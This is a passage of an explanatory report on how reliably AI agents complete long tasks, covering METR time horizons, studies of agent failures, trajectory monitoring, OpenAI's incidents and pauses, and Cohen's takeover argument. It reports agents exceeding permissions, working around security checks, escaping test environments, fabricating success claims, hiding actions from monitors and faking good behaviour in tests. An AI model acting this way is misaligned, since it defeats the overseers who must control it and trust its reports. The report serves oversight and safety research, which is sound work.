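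Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### What Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons show

METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs*, put this Anthropic model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

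METR takes both horizons from the same fitted curve, so those two numbers determine the rest of it. The table compares this curve with a constant failure rate.

| Human time for the task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate predicts. Earlier models deviated in the same way, but by less. A constant failure rate implies that a model's 80% horizon is about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it was four to six times shorter. For Opus 4.5, it is almost eleven times shorter.

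Some of the gap may be noise. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon, quoted in a discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27. The comparison is rough, because a change in one horizon would usually shift the other too. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for Opus 4.5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the choice of curve and the small number of tasks among the main sources of uncertainty.

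The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about 7 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at a single task length would take about 300 independent tasks without a failure, more than the 230 or so tasks of all lengths in METR's newer set. A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 should test it on many tasks of the kind it will do, rather than rely on a calculation from its 50% horizon.

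### Do agents fail less often as a run goes on?

One explanation for the gap is that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. An agent that had survived the difficult early part of a task, on this reading, would be less likely to fail later.

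Ord changed his mind because of this result, and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. But he was puzzled that Opus 4.5's κ was similar to that of other models, because a lower κ would have explained its low 80% horizon. With κ at 0.6, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27 minutes.

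Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks (the hard ones) and 10 hours on the other 70% (the easy ones). On 27-minute tasks its average success is 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × 97%, or 80%. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes it fails nearly all the hard ones and completes 72% of the easy ones, for an average of 50%. These task lengths are Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% time horizons. The failure rate appears to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

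Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can come either from a mix of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks on which the failure rate rises. Collecting more tasks would not show which of the three explanations is right, because all three fit the same curve.

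Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also indicates how much the mix of tasks matters. According to Zhao, allowing tasks that take humans the same amount of time to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten.

Zhao solves this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at the same one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length and the runs are independent. If two successes at a one-hour task are instead as likely as one success at a 90-minute task, the failure rate must rise during the task.

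Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling rate. For the five leading models in the older data, including Opus 4.5, runs from different batches gave evidence against a constant or falling rate. The newer data were less clear. Three of the five leading models that he could test in this way gave the same result. But when he used all pairs of runs on tasks that METR had timed people doing, leaving out tasks with estimated times, none of ten models did.

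The method also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for three more hours. If long tasks are harder for AI for reasons other than their length, the failure rate could appear to rise when it doesn't. The evidence is too weak to show that the rate rises, but it gives no reason to supervise an agent less closely after it has worked for several hours without trouble.

### Early errors in coding runs

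A success curve doesn't show when an agent went wrong, so researchers have to read trajectories to find out. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three agent programs. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people then read every failed run and decided the final labels.

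The researchers marked the "decisive error" that led to failure, the step after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Event in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Last chance of recovery passes | About 12 |
| First visible sign | About 16 |
| Run ends | 27 |

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent continued as if the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The mistake became visible at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and got a message that it was not in a repository.

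The median fatal error could come early even if early steps are no riskier than later ones. With a constant chance of error per step and the 34% success rate in these runs, it would come about 37% of the way through a failed run. Here it came at about step 7 of 27, or 26%. Failed runs also contain many wasted steps after the error, which make the error look earlier as a share of the run.

"Last chance" means only the point after which the researchers saw no successful recovery by the agent. A person might still have been able to help after that point. For example, someone who looked at the website run at step 20 could have moved the pages into the right folder.

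In 58% of failed runs, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 33%. The most common single cause, at 31%, was an untested assumption. One agent received the message "sudo: not found", which meant sudo, a program for running commands as an administrator, wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the shared folder somewhere else.

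In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one mistake. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Part of that difference is inevitable, because an agent that makes a serious error can succeed only by correcting it. But the similar frequency of signals suggests that agents had less trouble noticing problems than acting on them.

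An error at one step often doesn't ruin the run, so p in the constant-failure model has to be the chance of an error that the agent never repairs. An agent could therefore become more reliable on long tasks by repairing more of its errors, even if it made just as many.

### Contrary evidence that no agent used

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of agents. They examined 95 failed runs from six systems, mostly on questions that required searching the web or analysing files. For each run they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, any earlier evidence against it, and what the agents did about that evidence.

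In the 88 runs from the researchers' main dataset, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared a further 67% of the run later. The second figure overstates how long the problem was invisible, because the researchers dated the failure to the final wrong answer or the end of the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues' measure, the first visible sign of a problem, better indicates when someone could have noticed it.

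In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. One agent assigned to verify distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

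An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the same false belief, so they went wrong again in a slightly different way.

Returning an agent to an earlier point would fix only some failed runs. The researchers judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

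Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done to other systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a run from another benchmark, set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The account was still renamed, and resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the name back.

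The study has important limits. It includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed. Most runs were short. The median in the larger of its two main groups was nine steps, so a fault 0.18 of the way through a run of that length occurs at about step two. The study also records the earliest fault in each run, which by definition tends to place errors early.

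A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and no human repeated it for comparison. The researchers compared Claude's answers with existing human labels of the step that decided each failure, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. Where they differed by more, Claude usually put the fault earlier. The coding study is stronger evidence that errors enter early, because people checked its labels and it included successful runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues add detail about why agents fail to correct these errors.

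### Longer tasks and simulated businesses

Comparing short tasks with unrelated long ones doesn't show whether length itself causes failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues addressed this with HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer in controlled ways. One method inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before changing a file. Another combines several independent tasks into one. The researchers collected more than 3,100 trajectories from models in the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, covering websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

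On HORIZON, success usually held fairly steady at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks, while even small extensions made robot tasks much harder. A constant failure rate would instead reduce success by the same proportion with every added subtask of equal difficulty, for example from 90% to 81% to 73%. The results fit a failure rate that rises with length better than one that falls. But combining tasks also makes planning harder, so the added steps may not have been equally difficult.

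Some of the failures came from forgetting an instruction or building on an earlier error. One agent, told to buy only new products, set the right filter but later put a refurbished item in the basket, although the instruction was still in its input. In a database task, an early table included deleted records, so every later calculation that used the table came out too high. An error like this doesn't cause a crash, so people may not notice it until they compare the result with another source.

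The researchers used a language model to classify these failures. Its labels for 40 of them agreed well with a human annotator's (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). The exact share of each kind of failure is therefore uncertain.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep simple work going for a long time by having it run a simulated vending machine business. Each subtask was easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that every model in that test had some runs that went off course after the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how often current models fail in this way.

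A later version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year, and its Arena has several agents compete. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending operations, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, an agent that forgot a delivery in March and then raised its prices could end the year with the same balance as one that managed its stock well.

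### Which checks could catch an error in time

Untested assumptions caused nearly a third of the coding failures, and the easiest check is to test an assumption before building on it. In the website run, one command that printed the current folder would have exposed the mistake at step 3. Such a check has to come quickly, because the median decisive error in the coding study left the agent one step to recover, and only 20% of these errors left more than ten. A person who reviewed the run every ten steps would often be too late for the agent to recover, although they might still be able to repair the damage themselves.

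The check should also use new information from outside the agent. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that asking a model to correct itself without external evidence doesn't reliably improve its reasoning. Reopening the file or looking up the account name can contradict a false belief, while asking the agent whether it is sure may only make it repeat the belief. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that checking beliefs against the environment could have caught the error in 43% of their runs, and that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught it in 74%. They judged finished runs, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

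Acceptance criteria fixed at the start would help with a different kind of error, one that is present before the work begins. This happened in 12 of 59 runs by one of the systems, mostly because the managing agent had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. The criteria should come from the user's original request, because a verifier that sees only the team's version of the task would approve a correct answer to the wrong question.

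Zhao, Li and colleagues tested the value of such criteria by giving a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first part of a run and asking whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. When the monitor was given only the task's name, it caught 18% of the runs that had passed that point. When it was also given the task's main requirements, it caught 29%. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, which a monitor can't detect without knowing the requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%.

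This monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the last chance of recovery had passed. Checking more often would raise more false alarms. On early parts of successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms 2% to 3% of the time. At 2.5%, ten independent checks would interrupt 22% of successful runs. Checks on the same run are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a developer should measure it over whole runs before letting a monitor stop an agent automatically.

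A monitor like this can still limit damage and wasted work. Only 18% of failed agents in the coding study stopped soon after their last chance to recover. Most of the others repaired the wrong thing, repeated the same approach or ran checks that could no longer help. Trajectory-level monitoring, which OpenAI uses for a long-running model, can detect such patterns even when each action looks reasonable by itself.

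### What a final score misses

Evaluators still need to test the finished work, partly because agents' own reports are unreliable. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, and most of the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. Terminal-Bench scored these runs correctly because it tests the final state of the computer rather than the agent's claims.

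But a final test covers only what its designer thought to check. If the agent in the simulated company had eventually found the repository and started the server, a test of those two results would have passed it even though the account was still renamed. Chen and colleagues also note that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, reflects weak tests or leaked answers.

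A run can even be scored on an answer that no agent wrote. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators blamed one of the other agents for 21 of these 25 failures. Someone who used their labels to improve the system would have worked on the wrong part.

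An evaluator who scored every step and deducted points for each error would penalise an agent for trying something, seeing it fail and changing course. Most of the coding agents that succeeded made errors and corrected them, so it would be better to score whether an agent corrected its errors and how many steps that took. In the coding study, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts took 12, so a developer could have an agent stop and ask for help when a repair takes much longer than usual.

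## OpenAI's withdrawal and return of a long-running model

An agent that keeps trying after a failed step can repair its own mistakes, but it may also keep trying after it meets a restriction. OpenAI had this problem with a model it built to work alone for very long periods. In spring 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company began using the model internally.

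### Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed

OpenAI limited access to the model and monitored its work. The model took actions it had no permission to take, and the company's tests had not revealed this behaviour before deployment. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring. It then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in that time.

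In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the benchmark's rules, which required submitting results on a public website. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, whereas earlier models had given up.

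In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. A security check blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the check. It wrote that it was doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Several later record entries credit it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but if the model had published something confidential, pausing it would not have made the information secret again.

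The public submission happened during an evaluation of the model's research ability, which revealed the behaviour although it wasn't designed to look for it. Developers who run long capability tests should check the records for safety problems as well as looking at the scores.

### Testing an agent for as long as it will work

OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match real use in both the kind of work and the length of runs. A thirty-minute test of the benchmark task would have ended before the model found a way around the restrictions.

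Many short tests can sometimes replace a long one. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in 200 hours of work on average. If this is equally likely at any moment, a hundred one-hour tests and a single 100-hour run both have a 39% chance of revealing it (1 − e^(−100/200)). But if the agent does it only after several hours of failed attempts, no number of one-hour tests will reveal it.

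Long tests are expensive because showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 incident-free runs, or about 50,000 hours of agent work if each run lasts a week. An evaluator can run them side by side and finish in a week, a short wait compared with ten years for a mortgage. Starting some tests from saved records of real runs, in which the agent has already worked for many hours, would reduce the cost.

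OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. After the company trained the model to remember them, the model "remained aligned" through longer runs. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement.

Models may forget instructions because a long run produces more text than they can process at once. Agent programs often replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If an instruction has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction, it has an 85% chance of surviving eight. Compaction can't explain every lapse, because HORIZON's shopping agent ignored an instruction that was still in its input. Better memory might not have prevented the public submission, because the model had two conflicting instructions and may have prioritized the wrong one.

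### Judging the whole sequence of actions

Many safety controls check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI argues that when an agent works for hours or days, these checks no longer show what it is working towards.

For example, a company may allow its agent to look up customers' addresses, save data in a spreadsheet and email spreadsheets to suppliers, but it would not want the agent to do all three with the same data. To detect this, a monitor needs a record of where the data in the spreadsheet came from, and the agent may have looked it up several hours earlier.

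The attempt to obtain private solutions is a less clear example, because the security check did block one of the model's actions. The model could then try again. A simpler rule requiring an agent to stop and ask after a security block might have been enough. But it would interrupt a lot of harmless work, and it would not protect the customers' addresses, because none of the actions in that case triggers a block.

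OpenAI's trajectory-level monitor checks the run in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including past actions and the monitor's interventions. Users need this record to judge an alert, since the action that triggered it may look harmless by itself.

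One weakness of leaving the decision to the user is that they want the task finished and may know little about security. If an agent appears to be breaking a company rule, the alert should also go to someone with no stake in the result.

The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company says this has not weakened the safeguards, but it gives no rates for false alarms or missed violations. A less sensitive monitor usually misses more violations, so developers should repeat their tests after each change like this.

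### Replaying the incidents

OpenAI turned the failures it observed into new evaluations. It reports that when the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in actual use. This is useful evidence, but the evaluations cover only failures that somebody noticed. OpenAI should also keep some incidents out of training, as with the savings adviser's early measures.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by returning the model to a small set of situations in which it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

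The test is weak evidence about how often the safeguards would miss something serious. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed. If it replayed twenty independent situations and the safeguards missed nothing serious, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The set also leaves out any misbehaviour that the original monitoring missed, which a new monitor most needs to catch.

The model may not have repeated its earlier actions either, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly. A replay in which the model behaves well barely tests the monitor. OpenAI could also run the monitor on the original records, which are certain to contain the unwanted actions. That would not show how the model reacts to being paused, so both tests are worth doing.

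OpenAI's severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. OpenAI might have rated these actions as more serious if it had judged them by what would have happened had they succeeded. An outside reviewer would be better placed to make that judgement.

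### Limited deployment as a form of evaluation

OpenAI concludes more broadly that developers should treat a limited release as part of evaluation. They would give a model to a few people, watch it closely, pause it if something goes wrong and expand access only after fixing the problem. The case supports this approach because limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed.

However, a limited release can reveal only failures that appear while it lasts and that someone detects. This model's misconduct appeared within hours, but a month of limited access to an AI pension adviser would not show whether its clients will have enough money in thirty years. Real use also carries risks, as the public submission showed, so developers should at first restrict both what a model can reach and how many people can use it.

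### Reviewing millions of words

Testing agents over long runs produces more text than people can practically read. One agent in a research evaluation generated almost 13 million tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. Reading them all would take about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used this run in *Transect* to demonstrate an open-source program from AISI and Meridian Labs for reviewing long records. The evaluator first defines the kinds of activity to look for, such as debugging or writing. The program puts the agent's outputs on a timeline and adds recorded facts, including messages from people, compactions and the number of tokens used. Language models then label what the agent was doing at each point. A reviewer can trace each label back to the original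 text.

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, had to write a machine learning paper on a question that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. It delegated parts of the job to 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as proposing a hypothesis. About three quarters of the tokens used for new work went to writing and reviewing the manuscript. These patterns would be hard to see in the finished paper.

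In the review, the researchers also could not confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references in public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but it helps a reviewer decide which references to check.

The labels need checking. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times and gave the same research label every time for 82% of outputs. This shows how consistent the labels are but not whether they are accurate, and no human labelled the outputs for comparison. The judge was also the same model as the agent, so it may have overlooked the agent's mistakes for the same reasons the agent made them. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a missing label is only weak evidence that the agent didn't do something.

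Some of the program's defaults are unsuitable for finding misconduct. If the evaluator doesn't choose which attempts to analyse, the program selects the earliest successful one. It also labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do. A sub-agent that was asked to search the literature but spent its time on something forbidden would still have the literature label.

This kind of review requires many judgements. Pilditch and colleagues labelled 580 outputs five times for each of two sets of categories, which produced 2,900 judgements per set. They don't claim that the program saves time or money, and they didn't test whether reviewers find more problems with it than without it. The program analyses completed runs, so a developer would still need a monitor that can stop an agent while it works.

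### Later pauses in training

The safeguards for the long-running model did not cover all of OpenAI's research. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, applying the idea of a limited release to training.

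Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. The company extended the monitoring and divided it into stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to an automated investigator that uses more.

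Suppose the investigator costs 100 times as much to run as the classifier and receives 1% of the material. If running the classifier on everything costs 1 unit, using both costs 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 units, compared with 100 for sending everything to the investigator. But the investigator never sees what the classifier misses, so if each stage catches 90% of the real problems that reach it, together they catch 81%. A sequence of harmless-looking steps may be especially likely to get past the classifier, although a model's internal activity at one token also reflects the text before it.

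In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown ways to escape and reach the internet. The company closed these routes and barred the models from internet access during training.

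Two outside reviewers, METR and the safety group Redwood Research, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this. Even an excellent trajectory-level monitor would miss a violation if its input did not include the relevant actions.

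By November, OpenAI had added a system called Control Room that can cut off a research job's access to a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this takes at most 35 seconds and that a monitoring model can give the order. It also says such a monitor detected the September incident. The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so the damage an agent can do also depends on how long the monitor takes to notice a problem. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or the number of jobs stopped by false alarms.

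### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that the company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it had dropped the release. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model avoided tasks less often. But it fell short of the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

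This time, internal tests revealed the problem before release. One cancelled release is not enough evidence to conclude that the evaluations OpenAI built from earlier incidents made the difference.

The reporting problem matters for oversight of long runs because a user who returns after a day will probably read the agent's summary first. If that summary may be false, the user needs the surrounding program to keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

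OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarised an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests. On 30 November Anthropic announced it would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying no safety incident had caused the delay.

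OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one condition he suggests is an alternative to monitors that read a model's reasoning. Such a monitor could detect the long-running model's intention because the model wrote down that it was working around a security check. A model that left this out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch.

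## Proposals to restrict AI agents by how far ahead they plan or how long they act alone

OpenAI let people inside the company use its model, discovered the model's misconduct, and then paused access. Some researchers expect this approach to fail with more capable agents because those agents might prevent anyone from pausing them. These researchers want governments to restrict such agents in advance. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues would restrict them by planning horizon, or how far into the future their objectives extend. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research would restrict them by run length, or the number of actions they take without a human turn. Both proposals are stricter for longer horizons, whereas the FDA's rule is stricter for urgent advice.

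The two limits would apply to different systems.

| System | Planning horizon | Run length | Limit that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension adviser trained on clients' simulated savings at 65 | Thirty years | One reply | Planning horizon |
| Coding agent rewarded separately for each test it passes | Minutes | A week | Run length |
| Agent that manages a company and is rewarded for its value in ten years | Ten years | Months | Both |

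### The case against long-term planning agents

Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published their proposal in *Science* in 2024. Cohen explained it that September in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy group. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to favour those with better expected results for a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a long period.

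*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement by CHAI, Cohen's institute at Berkeley, quotes the main recommendation: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). Under the proposal, governments would also tightly control the resources needed to build them.

One objection is that the definition covers harmless systems, such as a pension adviser whose actual goal is for its clients to retire comfortably. Cohen agrees that some long-term planners would be safe and even "magnificent", but he claims that nobody yet knows how to build a very capable one and be confident that it is safe.

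### Why a long planning horizon could favour taking control

In its simplest form, Cohen's argument has two premises. A very advanced reinforcement learning agent would be good at maximising its reward, and maximising reward requires removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the agent off. His more careful version, published in *AI Magazine*, makes these assumptions:

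1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty and gathers information when the benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward could bring high reward.
4. Experimenting with that source isn't extremely costly.
5. There is something it could do that would give it control.

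The third assumption is the least familiar. If a supervisor types a score into a computer after each task, the agent can't tell from experience whether its reward comes from good work or from the score on the computer, because the two have always gone together. It could find out by changing the score. If that raised its reward, its main remaining aim would be to keep the score high and stop anyone from changing it back. The risk of interruption would never fall to zero, so the agent could always use more resources to reduce it.

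An earlier article by Cohen and Marcus Hutter in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. LawZero's short biography *Michael Cohen* notes that this finding depends on several assumptions, and that in most of his research he looks for agents that violate them.

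People seem to be a counterexample, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted. Cohen replies that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm selects actions because they increase reward. In 2024 he thought that chatbots got most of their ability from imitating human text and that the reinforcement learning added to them was weak. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of their progress in coding and mathematics, so his argument now applies to more systems. But a model trained with rewards won't necessarily pursue reward itself in every situation.

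Another objection is that taking control may not be worth the cost. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step by working as intended, and the maximum is 1. Taking control would require 100 steps without reward, after which the agent would earn 1 per step forever. With a discount factor γ, taking control pays only if

γ^100 / (1 − γ) > 0.9 / (1 − γ)

which requires γ to be above about 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 would do better by working as intended. If the objective instead counts every step equally but ends after N steps, taking control pays only if N − 100 > 0.9N, so N has to exceed 1,000.

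If the attempt to take control had only an 80% chance of success, and failure meant no further reward, it would be worth less than ordinary work at any planning horizon. However, a patient agent could wait for a better opportunity, and an agent that earned only 0.5 per step from ordinary work would have more to gain. A long planning horizon therefore makes taking control more attractive, but not always worthwhile.

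Cohen has proposed a design that limits the planning horizon directly. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room, and its objective includes only the reward it receives during that conversation. When the person presses a button to leave, the conversation ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its words will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for businesses that need it to act quickly and often.

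The design has another drawback for advice. An agent rewarded for the person's immediate rating has an incentive to say whatever sounds best at the time, as Liang and colleagues' shopping advisers did. Training a pension adviser on outcomes at 65 would reduce that incentive but lengthen its planning horizon. A developer could avoid some of this conflict by using a separate model to predict the client's outcome and rewarding the adviser for that prediction within the conversation. But the adviser would then be learning to choose advice for its effects decades later, and a regulator would have to decide whether that made it a long-term planning agent.

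### Why passing a safety test might prove little

Testing whether an agent would escape human control seems to require giving it the chance, and a capable enough agent might succeed. An evaluator could instead test the agent in a simulation, where its actions have no real effects, and shut it down if it tried to escape.

Cohen expects testing in a simulation to work only until an agent recognises the simulation. After that, an agent that wants to be released has a reason to behave well during the test, whatever it plans to do afterwards. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would not show that this agent is safe, because the weaker agents didn't recognise that they were being tested.

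Suppose a tenth of the agents a developer might build would take control if they could, and half of those recognise the test and behave safely during it. If the test catches the other half and never fails a safe agent, passing lowers the chance that an agent is dangerous only from 10% to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95). If all the dangerous agents recognise the test and behave safely, the chance stays at 10%.

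The main reply to Cohen is that evaluators have other evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning, its internal activity and its behaviour in limited use. This helps with current systems, but a more capable agent might hide its reasoning or wait until it has wider access. Failed tests also remain informative, since a dangerous agent trying to get released has no reason to fail. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release because of what it found in internal tests. Testing is therefore still useful, although Cohen's argument is a reason to doubt a pass from a very capable agent.

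### How a ban would work

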